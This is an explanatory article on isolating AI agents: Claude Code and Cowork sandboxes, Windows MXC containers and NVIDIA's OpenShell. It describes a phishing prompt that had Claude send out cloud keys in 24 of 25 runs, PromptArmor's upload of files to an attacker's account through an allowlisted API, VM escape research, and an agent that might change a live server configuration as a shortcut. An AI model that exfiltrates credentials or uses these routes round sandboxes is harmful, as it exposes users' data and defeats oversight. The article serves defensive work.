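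Claude Code had treated a project's settings as the user's own because they were on the user's disk, even though a stranger had written them. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by preventing Claude Code from reading or running anything from the project's settings until the user accepts the folder. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

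The sandbox would not have stopped the hook, because hooks run outside it. After the fix, a hook still runs with full access if the user accepts the project that contains it.

### A request from a deceived employee

In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested the company's defences by sending an employee an email disguised as an ordinary request from a colleague. The email contained a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud access keys and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Anthropic then repeated it for a total of 25 runs, and Claude sent out the keys in 24 of them.

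The 96% success rate shows that Claude almost always followed one well-written prompt when it came from its own user. It doesn't measure how often employees would fall for the email. Anthropic's defences in the model are designed to detect instructions that conflict with the user's request, but here the instructions were the user's request. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have followed it too.

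A permission prompt would not have helped much either, because it would have gone to the person who had just been deceived. An automatic reviewer might have refused, and Codex's is instructed to block sending credentials to untrusted destinations. But it would have had to recognise the theft among ordinary setup steps, even though the user appeared to approve. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment are reliable in this situation. The agent can't send the keys if it can't open the file that holds them or can't connect to the outside address, regardless of who gave the instruction or why.

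The default settings provide only part of this protection. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files containing access keys unless someone forbids it, and Codex's usual mode lets them read almost anything. The defaults therefore rely mainly on the network limit to prevent theft. In both products, depending on the settings, the agent can ask the user to allow a connection that the sandbox blocks, and a deceived user might well agree. To stop this kind of theft reliably, a company has to impose limits that its employees can't waive.

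Some systems keep keys away from the agent. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it prepares the environment and removes them before the agent starts. Claude Code's cloud sessions can use stored keys without reading them, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. For laptops, Willison has released prototype sandboxes in which commands can access only the folders the user has chosen. A proxy outside the sandbox adds the key to each request for an approved service. A command in the sandbox can't send out the key, but it can still use the service with all the key's permissions.

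## Claude Cowork: a virtual machine with chosen folders

Claude Cowork writes and runs commands much as Claude Code does, but most of its users are office workers who can't read them. Anthropic gives the example of a one-line command that finds every temporary file in a folder and deletes it. The only sign of the deletion is the abbreviation "rm", and a user who doesn't know what that means can't judge whether to approve the command. Even developers, who do know, approve too many commands when they are asked repeatedly.

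Anthropic concluded that the less users can judge an agent's actions, the stronger its isolation should be. If it takes expertise to approve an exception, administrators should set a boundary that always applies. The clerk still has to decide which folders Claude may use, but that is easier. Someone in the accounts department probably knows better than any programmer whether Claude should work in the invoices folder.

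### A separate Linux system

The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own Linux operating system, disk and list of running programs. Virtualisation software built into macOS and Windows creates the virtual machine and keeps it separate from the real computer, called the host. The virtual machine has access to only two folders on the host's disk, the one the user connects and Claude's settings folder. A command that searched the entire disk would find the invoices in the connected folder but not the clerk's payroll files elsewhere on the host. By default, the same search in Claude Code's sandbox would find both.

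The user's passwords and access keys stay in the host operating system's keychain. The virtual machine gets a token, a credential that works for one session and grants fewer rights than the user's own. Revoking the token doesn't affect the user's credentials.

The agent runtime was also inside the virtual machine, so, unlike in Claude Code, no program outside the virtual machine could grant exceptions. A malicious document could still have made Claude damage files in the connected folder, but it couldn't have made Claude run commands on the host.

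Anthropic counts six isolation mechanisms in this design. Two of them work outside the core of the Linux system, so they should hold even if the agent gains full control of the virtual machine. However, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, researchers at Accomplish AI showed in July 2026 that code in a Mac's virtual machine could read and change files far outside the connected folder. Anthropic closed the researchers' report without a direct fix, but the version it released afterwards avoids the problem by running sessions in the cloud by default.

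### Folders, modes and links

A connected folder is part of the user's real disk, so any change Claude makes takes effect immediately. The user doesn't get a separate copy to inspect first. Cowork limits the possible damage with three mount modes, which determine what the virtual machine may do with a folder:

- **Read-only:** Claude can open the files but can't change them.
- **Read-write:** Claude can create, change and delete files.
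- **Read-write without delete:** Claude can create and change files but can't delete them.

The clerk might connect a folder of supplier contracts as read-only and use the third mode for the spreadsheets. That mode prevents Claude from deleting a spreadsheet, but Claude could still replace every total in it with a wrong one. Anthropic also requires the user's permission before Cowork permanently deletes a file, but this requirement doesn't cover overwriting either. Backups protect against both deletion and overwriting, and Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* recommends them for important files.

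Administrators can restrict which folders users may connect. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*, written for companies that get Claude's models through another provider, describes three settings. If the administrator sets no list of allowed folders, users can connect any folder they can open themselves. If there is a list, they can connect only folders inside the listed ones. If the list is empty, they can't connect any folders, and Claude can work only in its own temporary space.

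Anthropic advises against listing a user's whole home folder, because it contains keys for signing in to other computers and files that run automatically when a shell starts. Administrators can now make listed folders read-only, which prevents changes, but Claude can still read any keys inside and might send them elsewhere. The read-only setting is weaker in Claude Code, which is part of the same desktop app. Anthropic says it restricts Claude's file tools there, but commands, hooks and MCP servers can still change the files.

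The software that enforces the list has to handle symbolic links, which are entries on the disk that point to another file or folder. Suppose the invoices folder contains a link called "March" that leads to the payroll folder. If the software checks only the written path, it allows access because "March" is inside the invoices folder. The operating system then follows the link and opens the payroll folder. To prevent this, the software has to find out where the link leads before comparing that location with the list. Anthropic's software does this, and it handles ".." in a path, which means "go up one folder", in the same way.

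The rules for drives on Windows are slightly different. A user can connect a folder on a USB stick, and Claude's file tools will work there, but shell commands can't reach it because the virtual machine doesn't mount the stick. Only the user can connect a network drive, by selecting it in a window. Claude can't connect one by supplying its path.

### What moved outside

At first, Cowork ran everything in the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, Claude couldn't reply to say what was wrong. Anthropic therefore moved the agent runtime onto the host and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine fails now, Claude can still talk to the user, work with files and use the web, but shell commands return an error until the virtual machine recovers.

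Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, which run on the user's computer, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit inside it and tended to break when it needed an update. Some couldn't work there at all because they needed to communicate with a program on the host, such as a database.

Anthropic considers the security effect of moving the runtime minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network addresses that code can reach. This is true of shell commands and scripts, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* lists several actions that now happen on the host in a local session, including web fetches and all of Claude's direct file reads and writes. Permission checks in the desktop app limit these actions instead.

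In the first version, a request to read the payroll folder failed because the virtual machine didn't contain the folder. Now the file tool runs in an app that has the clerk's access to the disk, and the request fails only if the app's check works. A mistake in that check, such as comparing a path before resolving its links, could expose everything the clerk can open. The OpenClaw agents have a similar weakness in their file controls. Anthropic warns that the parts a company builds for itself tend to be weaker than established virtualisation software.

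At least one version, Claude for Government, which is made for public agencies, also allows exceptions to the folder limits again. Anthropic's *Security and data handling* explains that its file tools ask the user before they read or write outside the connected folders. If an administrator has set a list of permitted folders, the app refuses anything outside the list. These requests are easier to judge than shell commands because each concerns a particular file, but a hurried user can still give the wrong answer. Shell commands run without approval by default because they stay in the virtual machine.

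Local MCP servers have even fewer limits. They run with the same permissions as any other program the user starts, so the list of connected folders doesn't confine them. Anthropic treats them like other software a user might install and leaves administrators to decide whether to turn them off. This is reasonable for a server the company has examined, but ordinary software doesn't usually receive requests from a model that also reads strangers' documents. An otherwise harmless database program could become dangerous if an injected instruction led Claude to use it to retrieve the wrong records.

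On computers that they manage, companies can still choose the stronger boundary through a setting, off by default, that runs the tools inside the virtual machine again. The setting slows file access and disables any tool that needs a program on the host. Anthropic describes it as "stronger isolation", which is hard to reconcile with its view that moving the tools out made little difference. The reliability problem was real, and an agent that freezes whenever its virtual machine fails would be little use to an office. But companies with confidential files on their laptops have good reason to consider the setting.

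### From the laptop to the cloud

Harmonic Security reports that Cowork has run on Anthropic's servers by default since July 2026. Each session gets a sandbox, which Anthropic's system destroys when the session ends. The agent runtime and the code run inside it, as they did in the first version of Cowork. The sandbox can't reach addresses on the company's internal network. Its only credentials are session tokens that expire within hours, and credentials for connectors stay outside it.

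Claude can still reach the laptop through the desktop app when the app is open. This access covers only the folders the user has connected, and the app checks each request. Screen control, however, isn't limited to those folders. Any local file Claude opens during a cloud session goes to Anthropic's servers for processing, so some companies may prefer to keep the work on the laptop despite the weaker boundary there.

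Cloud sessions are on by default for Team plans and off by default for Enterprise plans, and an owner can change either setting, according to Anthropic's guide for these plans. Existing desktop installations can continue to run sessions locally, and the government version always runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer.

Neither location limits what Claude does through the services it can use. If the clerk connects a mailbox and allows Claude to send from it, Claude can email people outside the company from either a cloud sandbox or a laptop.

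### An approved address and someone else's account

Cowork's virtual machine sends its network traffic through a proxy with an allowlist. The list has to include Anthropic's API, which programs use to send requests to Claude, because Cowork can't function without it. In January, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security company PromptArmor had found a way to send files out through this address.

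A malicious document in the connected folder could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because Anthropic's address was on its list of approved destinations. It treated traffic to an approved address as the user's own and didn't check whose account would receive the files, although all of Anthropic's API customers use the same address.

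Anthropic repaired this with a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that accepts requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the session token issued to that virtual machine. It therefore rejects an upload that uses another account's key. It also blocks request options that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic couldn't easily make this check on its servers, because requests from Cowork look the same there as any other API customer's. The information about which token belongs to a session is available only inside its virtual machine. However, code that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy. Cloud sessions also have a proxy outside the sandbox, which code in the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass.

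Anthropic concludes that adding an address to an allowlist permits every function available there. If the firm allows a file-sharing site so that Claude can download invoice templates, Claude can also upload documents to the site, perhaps to an account outside the company, unless another rule prevents it. Codex's proxy can block a separate upload address, but this helps only if the site has one. In the Cowork case, the harmful and essential functions shared an address, so the fix had to distinguish between accounts.

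Anthropic states that Cowork's network settings don't cover web search or MCP servers, including the Chrome extension, so a company could permit no addresses at all and still have data leave through an MCP server. Anthropic gives conflicting accounts of web fetches. Its safety page lists them as exempt from the network settings, but its architecture overview lists them as covered in local sessions. In the government version, the app checks every fetch against the allowlist and checks again if the website redirects it. Administrators who rely on the allowlist need to test which tools it covers, and to do so in a new session because changes to the settings don't affect sessions already in progress.

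### What the company's security software can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors the programs running on their computers and raises an alert if something looks suspicious. When Anthropic offered Cowork to companies, their security teams asked why EDR couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Because the virtual machine is isolated, EDR on the host detects it as a single program and can't inspect the Linux programs running within it. A script could search every invoice in the connected folder without EDR detecting that the script had started.

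A flaw in early versions made this blind spot more serious. NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that several Mac versions of Cowork didn't check the contents of the virtual machine's disk image before starting it. Malicious software on the Mac could have altered the image to run unwanted code in every later session, with access to the connected folders and out of view of the company's EDR.

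Anthropic now has a partial solution in beta. Cowork can install the company's EDR software in the virtual machine, but only if an administrator provides the vendor's signed package. The desktop app can send a record of each successful installation to the company's logging system, so administrators can find machines where it didn't work. The EDR software still can't monitor cloud sessions, because they don't run on the company's computers.

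Companies can also export Cowork's event logs through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending such records. In May 2026, Anthropic described these exports as logs to retrieve after the fact and acknowledged that they weren't equivalent to live monitoring. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* now describes a real-time stream that a company's security system can use to raise alerts. The events include each tool call and show whether it succeeded, how long it took, and whether the user approved it or an existing permission allowed it. Events that follow from the same prompt share an identifier.

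By default, however, the events leave out the text of prompts and the details of tool calls. They show which folders the user connected but not which files Claude opened. They show that Claude ran a shell command and whether it worked, but not what the command was. Companies can turn on these details with a device setting, but it doesn't apply to sessions started on the web or a phone, or to scheduled tasks in the cloud, all cases in which the user is especially likely to be away from the computer.

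Even with full details, the events can't replace EDR, because they record Claude's instructions to its tools, whereas EDR inside the virtual machine can observe what happens next, including other programs that a script starts. Anthropic acknowledges that the exported events also don't replace an audit log for legal or regulatory purposes. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* stated that neither the audit log nor the Compliance API, a service through which companies retrieve records, included Cowork activity. Harmonic Security reports that Enterprise customers have had access to full session transcripts through the Compliance API since 26 August, but that the audit log still excluded Cowork in mid-September.

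An investigator looking into a theft like the one PromptArmor demonstrated would need more than one of these records. The default events would probably show an ordinary series of successful tool calls. EDR inside the virtual machine might show a program connecting to Anthropic's API, which is normal for Cowork. The investigator would need the transcript or the full text of the command to discover that the files went to someone else's account, and would have to notice that the API key in it wasn't the company's.

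## Windows: containers, agent accounts and separate sessions

Cowork's virtual machine keeps Claude's code away from most of the laptop, but when Claude uses the screen, it clicks on the employee's own desktop. Microsoft is in a good position to change that because Windows creates the accounts and desktops. Its first attempt was the agent workspace, which it previewed in late 2025. A broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), has been generally available since 7 October 2026.

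### An account and a desktop for each agent

Windows has long let two people stay signed in to one computer, each with their own session, meaning their own desktop and open programs. The agent workspace treats an agent much like a second person. According to Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), each agent gets its own Windows account and works in its own session. In the preview, people who tried to shut down the computer were warned that "someone else" was still using it.

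Microsoft built the workspace for agents such as Copilot Actions, a test feature that clicks, types and scrolls in ordinary apps. The agent can use any app installed for all users. To block its access to an app, the computer's owner has to install that app only for particular users.

Access to personal files is much coarser. At first, turning on the feature let agents read and change files in six folders (Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos) whenever they needed to. The only way to refuse was to turn the whole feature off. A later preview added a setting for each agent, with the options "Allow Always", "Ask every time" and "Never allow", but each choice still applies to all six folders. Users can't share Documents alone or make any of the folders read-only, though Cowork allows both.

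One of Microsoft's principles for agents, listed on the same support page, is that their privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". Permission for six folders at once is neither granular nor specific. "Ask every time" at least lets the clerk refuse on the next job.

Windows also runs many MCP servers in agent sessions. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, these servers can't directly reach the user's files, passwords, settings or open windows. They can use the internet, run programs in their own session and request access to the user's files. If the user agrees, the permission goes to the host app, which connects the user to the servers, and every server the app uses then has the same access. A clerk who gives an invoice reader access to the six folders may therefore also give it to a weather service, and either could send the files out over the internet.

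The separate session doesn't cover every server. Windows can't contain servers packaged as MCP bundles. The "Reduce protections for agent connectors" setting lets people run them anyway, with more access.

In June 2026, Microsoft still described the workspace as a preview on its support page. That month, it announced that MXC would also combine a separate account with a separate session, as one of several kinds of container. The workspace now looks like a trial of an idea that Microsoft is developing in MXC.

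### A policy outside the agent's control

With MXC, a developer writes a policy that sets which files and network addresses a program may use and whether it may use the clipboard and the screen. A technical analysis by Origin in June described the core of MXC as a single program that runs a command under such a policy. This program reads the policy, picks a type of container, translates the policy into operating-system restrictions, runs the command and returns the output.

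On macOS and Linux, the default restrictions come from Seatbelt and bubblewrap, which Codex and Claude Code already use, so MXC mostly gives developers a common way to write the rules. MXC matters more on Windows, where OpenAI had to build its own sandbox out of extra accounts and firewall rules. Codex now supports MXC, as Millward reports in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026), and Claude Code, which has had no sandbox of its own on ordinary Windows, is due to support it.

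Microsoft's October announcement, reposted in Windows 11 Forum's *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a developer asking an agent to update a website. The agent has to change the site's code and run the tools that build and test it. It may also need to read the live server's configuration to see how the site runs there. But it might decide that the fastest way to finish is to change that configuration, which could break the live site.

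In the format of the June preview, the main part of a policy for this job could look like this:

```
filesystem: {
  readwritePaths: ["C:\\work\\website"],
  readonlyPaths: ["C:\\work\\server-config", "C:\\tools"]
},
network: { allowOutbound: false },
timeoutMs: 30000
```

The first path is the website's code, which the agent may edit. The next two are the server configuration and the development tools, which it may only read. The last two lines block outgoing connections and set a 30-second limit. In the sample in CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026), version 1.0 instead writes the network rule as a default of "deny" for outgoing traffic.

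If the agent tries to save a change to the server configuration, the request goes to Windows, which checks the container's rights and refuses. Windows does so whether the model misjudged the task, a plug-in had a bug or a web page contained an injected instruction. The agent also can't add the folder to its own list, because the policy is outside the container. Millward adds that an agent can respond to a refusal by explaining why it can't finish, choosing a safer method or, where the software supports this, requesting help from the user or an administrator.

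The example works because the server configuration is a file on the computer that runs the agent. In many companies, people change a server's settings through a website or a cloud service. CodeReport Global points out that a sandbox can't control whether a user signed in to such a service may make changes there. If the developer gives the agent network access and an administrator's key to the server, the read-only folder won't protect the live site. The key's permissions also need to be limited, which only the service can do.

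A second gap is inside the folder the agent may edit. Website projects often include a script that installs the finished site on the server. The agent could change that script, and the developer might later run it outside the container with permission to alter the server. Codex protects a few places in the project folder, probably for a similar reason. With MXC, the developer could put such scripts in a separate read-only folder, or review every change before running them.

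### Writing the policy

With MXC, the developer must work out what a job requires, though some of this is easy to automate. The June toolkit included a function that lists the folders containing the computer's development tools, so developers don't have to find every compiler by hand. This may help with the unpredictable needs that deterred OpenAI from using AppContainer.

Developers can use an audit mode, which records everything a program tries to use. Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) recommends starting with this mode in a test environment to learn what an agent uses. But the mode disables the sandbox, so it is safe only with code the developer trusts.

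This kind of recording suits agents poorly because their jobs vary. A policy based on a test job of correcting a heading may block the next job if it needs the image folder. If the developer records twenty jobs and allows everything they used, the agent gets the rights for all twenty every time it runs. The recording also doesn't show whether the agent needed everything it opened.

Developers should also check that their version of Windows enforces each rule. In June, the preview couldn't yet block outgoing connections or filter network addresses on Windows, and it couldn't exclude a path inside a permitted folder. Microsoft warned in the project's notes that some policies were too permissive and that nobody should treat the containers as security boundaries yet. MXC is now generally available, so Microsoft supports it as a finished product, at least for its main type of container. But enforcement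 still varies between types, and CodeReport Global advises developers to test the exact combination they plan to use. Microsoft supports its process containers on Windows 11 from version 24H2.

### Who puts the agent in a container

A developer can use MXC to contain a single command, a plug-in, the agent runtime or the entire agent. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an arrangement for coding agents in which the agent runs in the user's own session, while its tool calls and code can run in containers. Cowork's local sessions work in much the same way. Both arrangements are weak in that the runtime keeps the user's rights.

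Companies may not want to leave these choices to developers. Microsoft is adding MXC policies to Intune, its service for managing company computers. *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) shows how an administrator can apply one policy to all known agents that support MXC or to particular agents. For each folder, the administrator can deny access, allow reading only, or allow reading and writing, which is far more precise than one answer for six folders. The feature was still in private preview on 20 November, so most companies can't use it yet.

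These policies govern how Windows responds when an agent requests a container. An agent that never requests one runs with the user's ordinary rights. A company that relies on MXC therefore also has to find and block agents that don't support it. Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents, is meant to help with this. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) describes a preview in which Intune marks a computer with an unapproved agent as noncompliant, which cuts the computer off from company data.

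### What each kind of isolation separates

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) presents process isolation, session isolation, micro-virtual machines and Windows 365 for Agents as options for different levels of risk. Process isolation restricts a program within the user's own session. Session isolation gives the agent a separate account and session, as the agent workspace did. A micro-virtual machine is a small virtual machine that starts with little more than what the code it runs needs. Windows 365 for Agents runs the agent on a Cloud PC, a Windows computer in Microsoft's data centres.

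| | Process isolation | Session isolation | Micro-virtual machine | Windows 365 for Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | User's files, within the policy | Agent account's files, plus any that the user or policy allows | Own disk, plus any shared folders | Cloud PC's files |
| Clipboard | User's, unless the policy blocks it | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Input devices | User's, within the policy | Separate | Separate | Separate |
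| Desktop | User's, within the policy | Separate | Separate, if it has one | Separate |
| Kernel | Shared | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Machine | Shared | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| Status | Generally available | Experimental in June, unclear since | Experimental | Generally available |

Process and session containers use the same Windows kernel as the user's own programs. The kernel is the core of the operating system and enforces the limits on every program, so code that exploits a flaw in it could escape from either kind of container. Microsoft cites research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. A micro-virtual machine has its own kernel, which the processor helps to keep separate from the main one. To escape, code would have to defeat the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Microsoft suggests this option for agents that handle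 sensitive data or run code from strangers, but it is still experimental.

It is harder to tell whether session isolation is finished. In June, it required an Insider Preview, a test version of Windows. Spcnet.it's list from late October marks the micro-virtual machines as experimental but not the session containers. CodeReport Global's summary from the same month could mean that both are experimental. The Intune preview covers only process isolation. A company that wants a supported product today should rely on process containers and Cloud PCs, and treat session containers as something to test.

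Cloud PCs provide the most separation because the agent isn't on the user's computer. If an attacker takes over the agent, Microsoft can discard the Cloud PC. Software borrows a Cloud PC from a pool, which can take up to 30 seconds, and receives one web address for the agent's tool calls and another for sharing the screen. The main drawback, as with any separate machine, is having to move files in and out. MXC doesn't work on Cloud PCs yet, so a company can't use the same policy on them and on laptops.

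### Agents that use the screen

Process isolation suits an agent that runs commands, but it doesn't adequately limit one that clicks buttons on the user's desktop. The MXC policy can restrict a program's use of the clipboard, display and windows. If it blocks the display, the agent can't see where to click. If it allows the agent to see and control the desktop, the agent can click "Send" in a mail program that runs outside the container with all the user's rights. The folder rules don't apply to that mail program, so the agent can use it to attach any file the user can open.

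In Microsoft's demonstration, Simular's computer-use agent Sai makes more limited use of MXC, to keep shell commands from writing outside a permitted workspace. This is useful because computer-use agents often run commands as well as clicking, but the clicks still need other controls.

In theory, session isolation is a much better match. Microsoft recommends it for automation that needs its own desktop, and it keeps the agent away from the user's windows, clipboard, mouse and keyboard. In the clerks' office, the half-finished letter would be on the clerks' desktop and the agent would be working on another, so a misplaced click by the agent couldn't send the letter.

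Microsoft's June plan limited the first release to non-interactive sessions. In Windows, a non-interactive session normally has no desktop that a person can see and receives no input from a mouse or keyboard. Such a session can run a long series of commands, but it isn't much use to an agent that needs to look at a spreadsheet and click on a cell. The agent workspace, which Microsoft had previewed half a year earlier, gave the agent a working desktop.

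It isn't clear whether the limit still applies. Microsoft's November developer page offers session containers but doesn't specify whether they are interactive, and the June plan promised only "additional capabilities" in later releases. Until Microsoft documents an interactive version, Windows 365 for Agents is the safer choice for screen work, because agents can already view the desktop, click and type there.

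A separate desktop also doesn't include the user's signed-in apps, which is good for security, but the agent still has to get the invoices. Signing it in to the office mailbox would let it send email again, and it might find the angry letter in the drafts folder. The firm could avoid this by setting up a separate mailbox for the agent and forwarding invoices there, or by setting up a shared folder and saving them in it.

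### One person and one agent

Separate accounts make activity records easier to interpret when a person and an agent work at the same time. With session isolation, Windows attributes everything in the container to the agent's identity. That identity can be a local account or one from Entra, Microsoft's service for managing a company's identities.

The separate account also makes permissions easier to change. The owner can remove an agent's access to a folder without affecting the person's own access, and one agent's permissions don't carry over to another. The agent also has its own clipboard, so it can't pick up a password that the person has just copied.

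Process isolation distinguishes the agent's activity from the user's less clearly, because the agent works inside the user's session. Microsoft's solution is to tag the programs an agent starts, along with their access tokens, so that security software can tell them apart from the user's own programs. In November, Microsoft said Entra's part in this was still to come.

Even a separate account identifies the agent only on the local computer. The mail service would still record a letter as coming from the office, so an investigator would have to match it to the local record. Cloud PCs have a similar weakness. According to Microsoft's *W365 for Agents API overview*, Windows 365 treats a session as an agent's only if the software supplies a token for that agent, and as a person's if it supplies only a user's identity.

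An agent account's permissions also stay the same from one task to the next. If the clerk chose "Allow Always" for the invoices in January, the agent can still open all six folders in March, when its task is to look up a train.

### Several people on one computer

In the agent workspace preview, only an administrator can turn on the agent features, but the setting then applies to everyone who uses the computer. If the two clerks have separate Windows accounts on the office computer, one might ask for the features and the other would get them too, perhaps without any explanation. Likewise, a parent who turned them on for a family computer would also turn them on for the children.

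Each clerk's private files are protected because they stay in that clerk's own profile. But an agent's account can open any folder available to all signed-in users, such as the computer's public folders. "Never allow" doesn't block this access, because it covers only the six personal folders. If one clerk leaves a list of salaries in a public folder, the other clerk's agent can read it.

The other clerk could have opened that list too, so the agent has no more access than its owner. But the agent also reads letters from suppliers, and an instruction injected into one of them could lead it to open the salary list. A folder that was safe to share among colleagues may therefore not be safe once their agents can open it. Before turning on the feature, an administrator should check what is in the shared folders and which apps are available to everyone.

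The protection is weaker if the clerks share a single Windows account, as they did at the start. The agent still has its own account, but Windows treats the two clerks as one user. Their files are in the same six folders, and if one of them chooses "Allow Always", the agent can open the other's files too. If something goes wrong, the records may show that the agent did it, but not which clerk gave the instruction. To record that as well, the firm has to give each clerk a separate account or have the agent runtime identify the person before it accepts a task.

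Microsoft's description of the workspace also doesn't explain what happens when two people with separate accounts use the same agent. It specifies one account for each agent, and one of its principles is that nobody except an agent's owner, not even the computer's administrator, should have special access to it. That suggests each person would have a separate copy. If both people's tasks ran under one agent account, files the agent saved while working for one person could be available when it worked for the other. An office with shared computers should test this with harmless files before it lets agents handle personnel records.

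## OpenShell and NemoClaw: a wrapper around self-hosted agents

Microsoft can build its limits into Windows, but the owner of a self-hosted agent has to find or set up limits for it. One such agent, OpenClaw, is always on, and people give it jobs by messaging it on WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or a similar service. According to the OpenClaw project, the agent's tools run directly on the owner's computer in the main session unless the owner configures a sandbox.

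NVIDIA offers two open-source tools for running self-hosted agents, OpenShell and NemoClaw. OpenShell is the wrapper. NVIDIA calls it a runtime, but it works outside the agent runtime and can hold OpenClaw, Claude Code or Codex without changes to their code. NemoClaw installs OpenClaw inside OpenShell with a starting policy and a connection to a model. NemoClaw has been in early preview since 16 March 2026, according to NVIDIA's release notes.

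### What a paired phone or computer exposes

OpenClaw's gateway is the program that receives messages, runs the model and passes on its tool calls. It can also act through other devices. According to OpenClaw's *Nodes* documentation, a phone or second computer connects to the gateway, identifies itself and lists the commands it offers. The owner then approves or rejects the pairing.

Each command has to pass two checks. The device must have listed it, and the gateway's rules for that type of device must allow it. Paired Windows and Mac computers start with these rules:

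| Function | Default |
|---|---|
| List the cameras | Available |
| Take a screenshot | Available |
| Report the location | Available once someone turns on location in the device's settings |
| Take a photo or video | Blocked until the owner opts in |
| Record the screen | Blocked until the owner opts in |

A paired Android phone can give the agent access to much more if its owner enables it, including notifications, recent photos, contacts, calendar entries and the call log. The agent can also search text messages and send new ones. Android asks for permission before the app uses the camera or microphone, and the camera works only while the app is open on the screen.

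The gateway allows screenshots without an opt-in, and treating them differently from recordings is hard to justify. A recording shows more, but a single screenshot of an open payroll sheet reveals the salaries. Someone who pairs an office computer so that the agent can display notifications there may also be giving it access to screenshots.

OpenClaw is stricter about shell commands on a paired computer. Whoever approves the pairing needs administrator rights in OpenClaw, and the paired computer keeps its own list of approved commands. An approval covers only the exact request. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw tries to tie the approval to that file and refuses to run it if the file has changed since the approval. If OpenClaw can't identify a single file, it refuses the command. This makes it harder for an agent to get a harmless script approved and then replace its contents.

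### Four layers outside the agent

NVIDIA argues that people want an always-on agent to be safe, capable and able to work alone, but existing setups provide only two of the three. An agent without access to files and tools can't finish the job, and one that asks permission before every step needs constant attention. An agent that has full access and never asks is restrained only by guardrails inside its own software, the weakness that Pirch and colleagues found in OpenClaw-type agents.

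OpenShell puts the checks outside the agent. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices*, as it stood in May 2026, describes four layers:

| Layer | What enforces it | Default | Can it change while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | OpenShell's proxy | Only listed addresses are reachable | Yes |
| Files | The Linux kernel and the container | The agent can change its workspace and temporary files, and can only read system folders | No, except for a lock on OpenClaw's settings |
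| Processes | The container software and the Linux kernel | Ordinary user account, at most 512 processes, no compilers | No |
| Model access | OpenShell's own gateway | Requests go to the model chosen at setup | Yes |

The file layer relies on Landlock, a part of the Linux kernel that limits which files a program may open. A program can tighten its own limits but not loosen them, which is probably why changing the folder list requires a new sandbox. Landlock requires kernel version 5.13 or later. On older systems, NemoClaw silently skips the Landlock rules and relies on the container's read-only folders, which are less precise. OpenShell has a strict setting that prevents a sandbox from starting without Landlock, but NemoClaw doesn't offer it. Owners with older systems could therefore have only part of their folder list enforced.

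The process layer keeps the agent from becoming an administrator inside the sandbox and blocks dangerous requests to the kernel. NemoClaw also tries to run OpenClaw's gateway under a separate account so that the agent can't stop the gateway and restart it with altered settings. But OpenShell sets a flag that prevents programs in the sandbox from gaining new rights. NVIDIA's guide acknowledges that this flag also stops the startup program from switching accounts, so the separation fails.

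The model layer determines where the agent's model requests go. Under the owner's policy, OpenShell can keep sensitive text on a local model and send other requests to Claude or GPT. The provider's access key stays outside the sandbox. In recent versions of NemoClaw, each new sandbox that uses one of the main hosted providers has its own link to that provider, while many older sandboxes still use a shared route. An owner who wants different agents to use different model services may have to recreate the older sandboxes.

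### From a refused connection to a log entry

Suppose the clerks' firm runs OpenClaw inside NemoClaw, and the agent has to download invoices from a supplier's website. In the format of NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, the rule for this could be:

```
network_policies:
  supplier_invoices:
    endpoints:
      - host: invoices.example.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
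        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: "/account-17/**"
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/curl
```

The rule lets one program, the download tool curl, fetch pages from the firm's own section of the site using GET, the web's standard request for reading. The proxy blocks the agent from uploading a file with a POST request or opening another customer's section.

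If nobody has written this rule yet, the first download goes as follows:

1. The agent starts curl, which tries to contact the supplier. The sandbox directs the connection to OpenShell's proxy.
2. OpenShell asks the Linux kernel which program is calling. It doesn't rely on the name that the program gives for itself.
3. The policy has no entry that combines curl with this address, so the proxy refuses the connection.
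4. OpenShell writes a log entry with the address, the port, the program and the reason for the refusal, as NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains.
5. The operator, the person who manages the sandbox, sees a prompt in a terminal window and approves or denies the address.
6. If the operator approves, OpenShell adds the address to the policy as a new revision. The agent can then try again without a restart.

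Operators can also edit the policy file directly and load it into the running sandbox. If the new version changes the rules for a website, OpenShell closes existing connections to that site before it forwards another request, according to NVIDIA. An agent therefore can't keep using old permissions through an earlier connection.

The approval remains in effect after the job ends and through restarts, until someone changes the policy or destroys and recreates the sandbox. If operators keep approving the same address, NVIDIA recommends that they write a permanent rule with limits on programs and paths, which suggests that a quick approval may be broader than a written rule.

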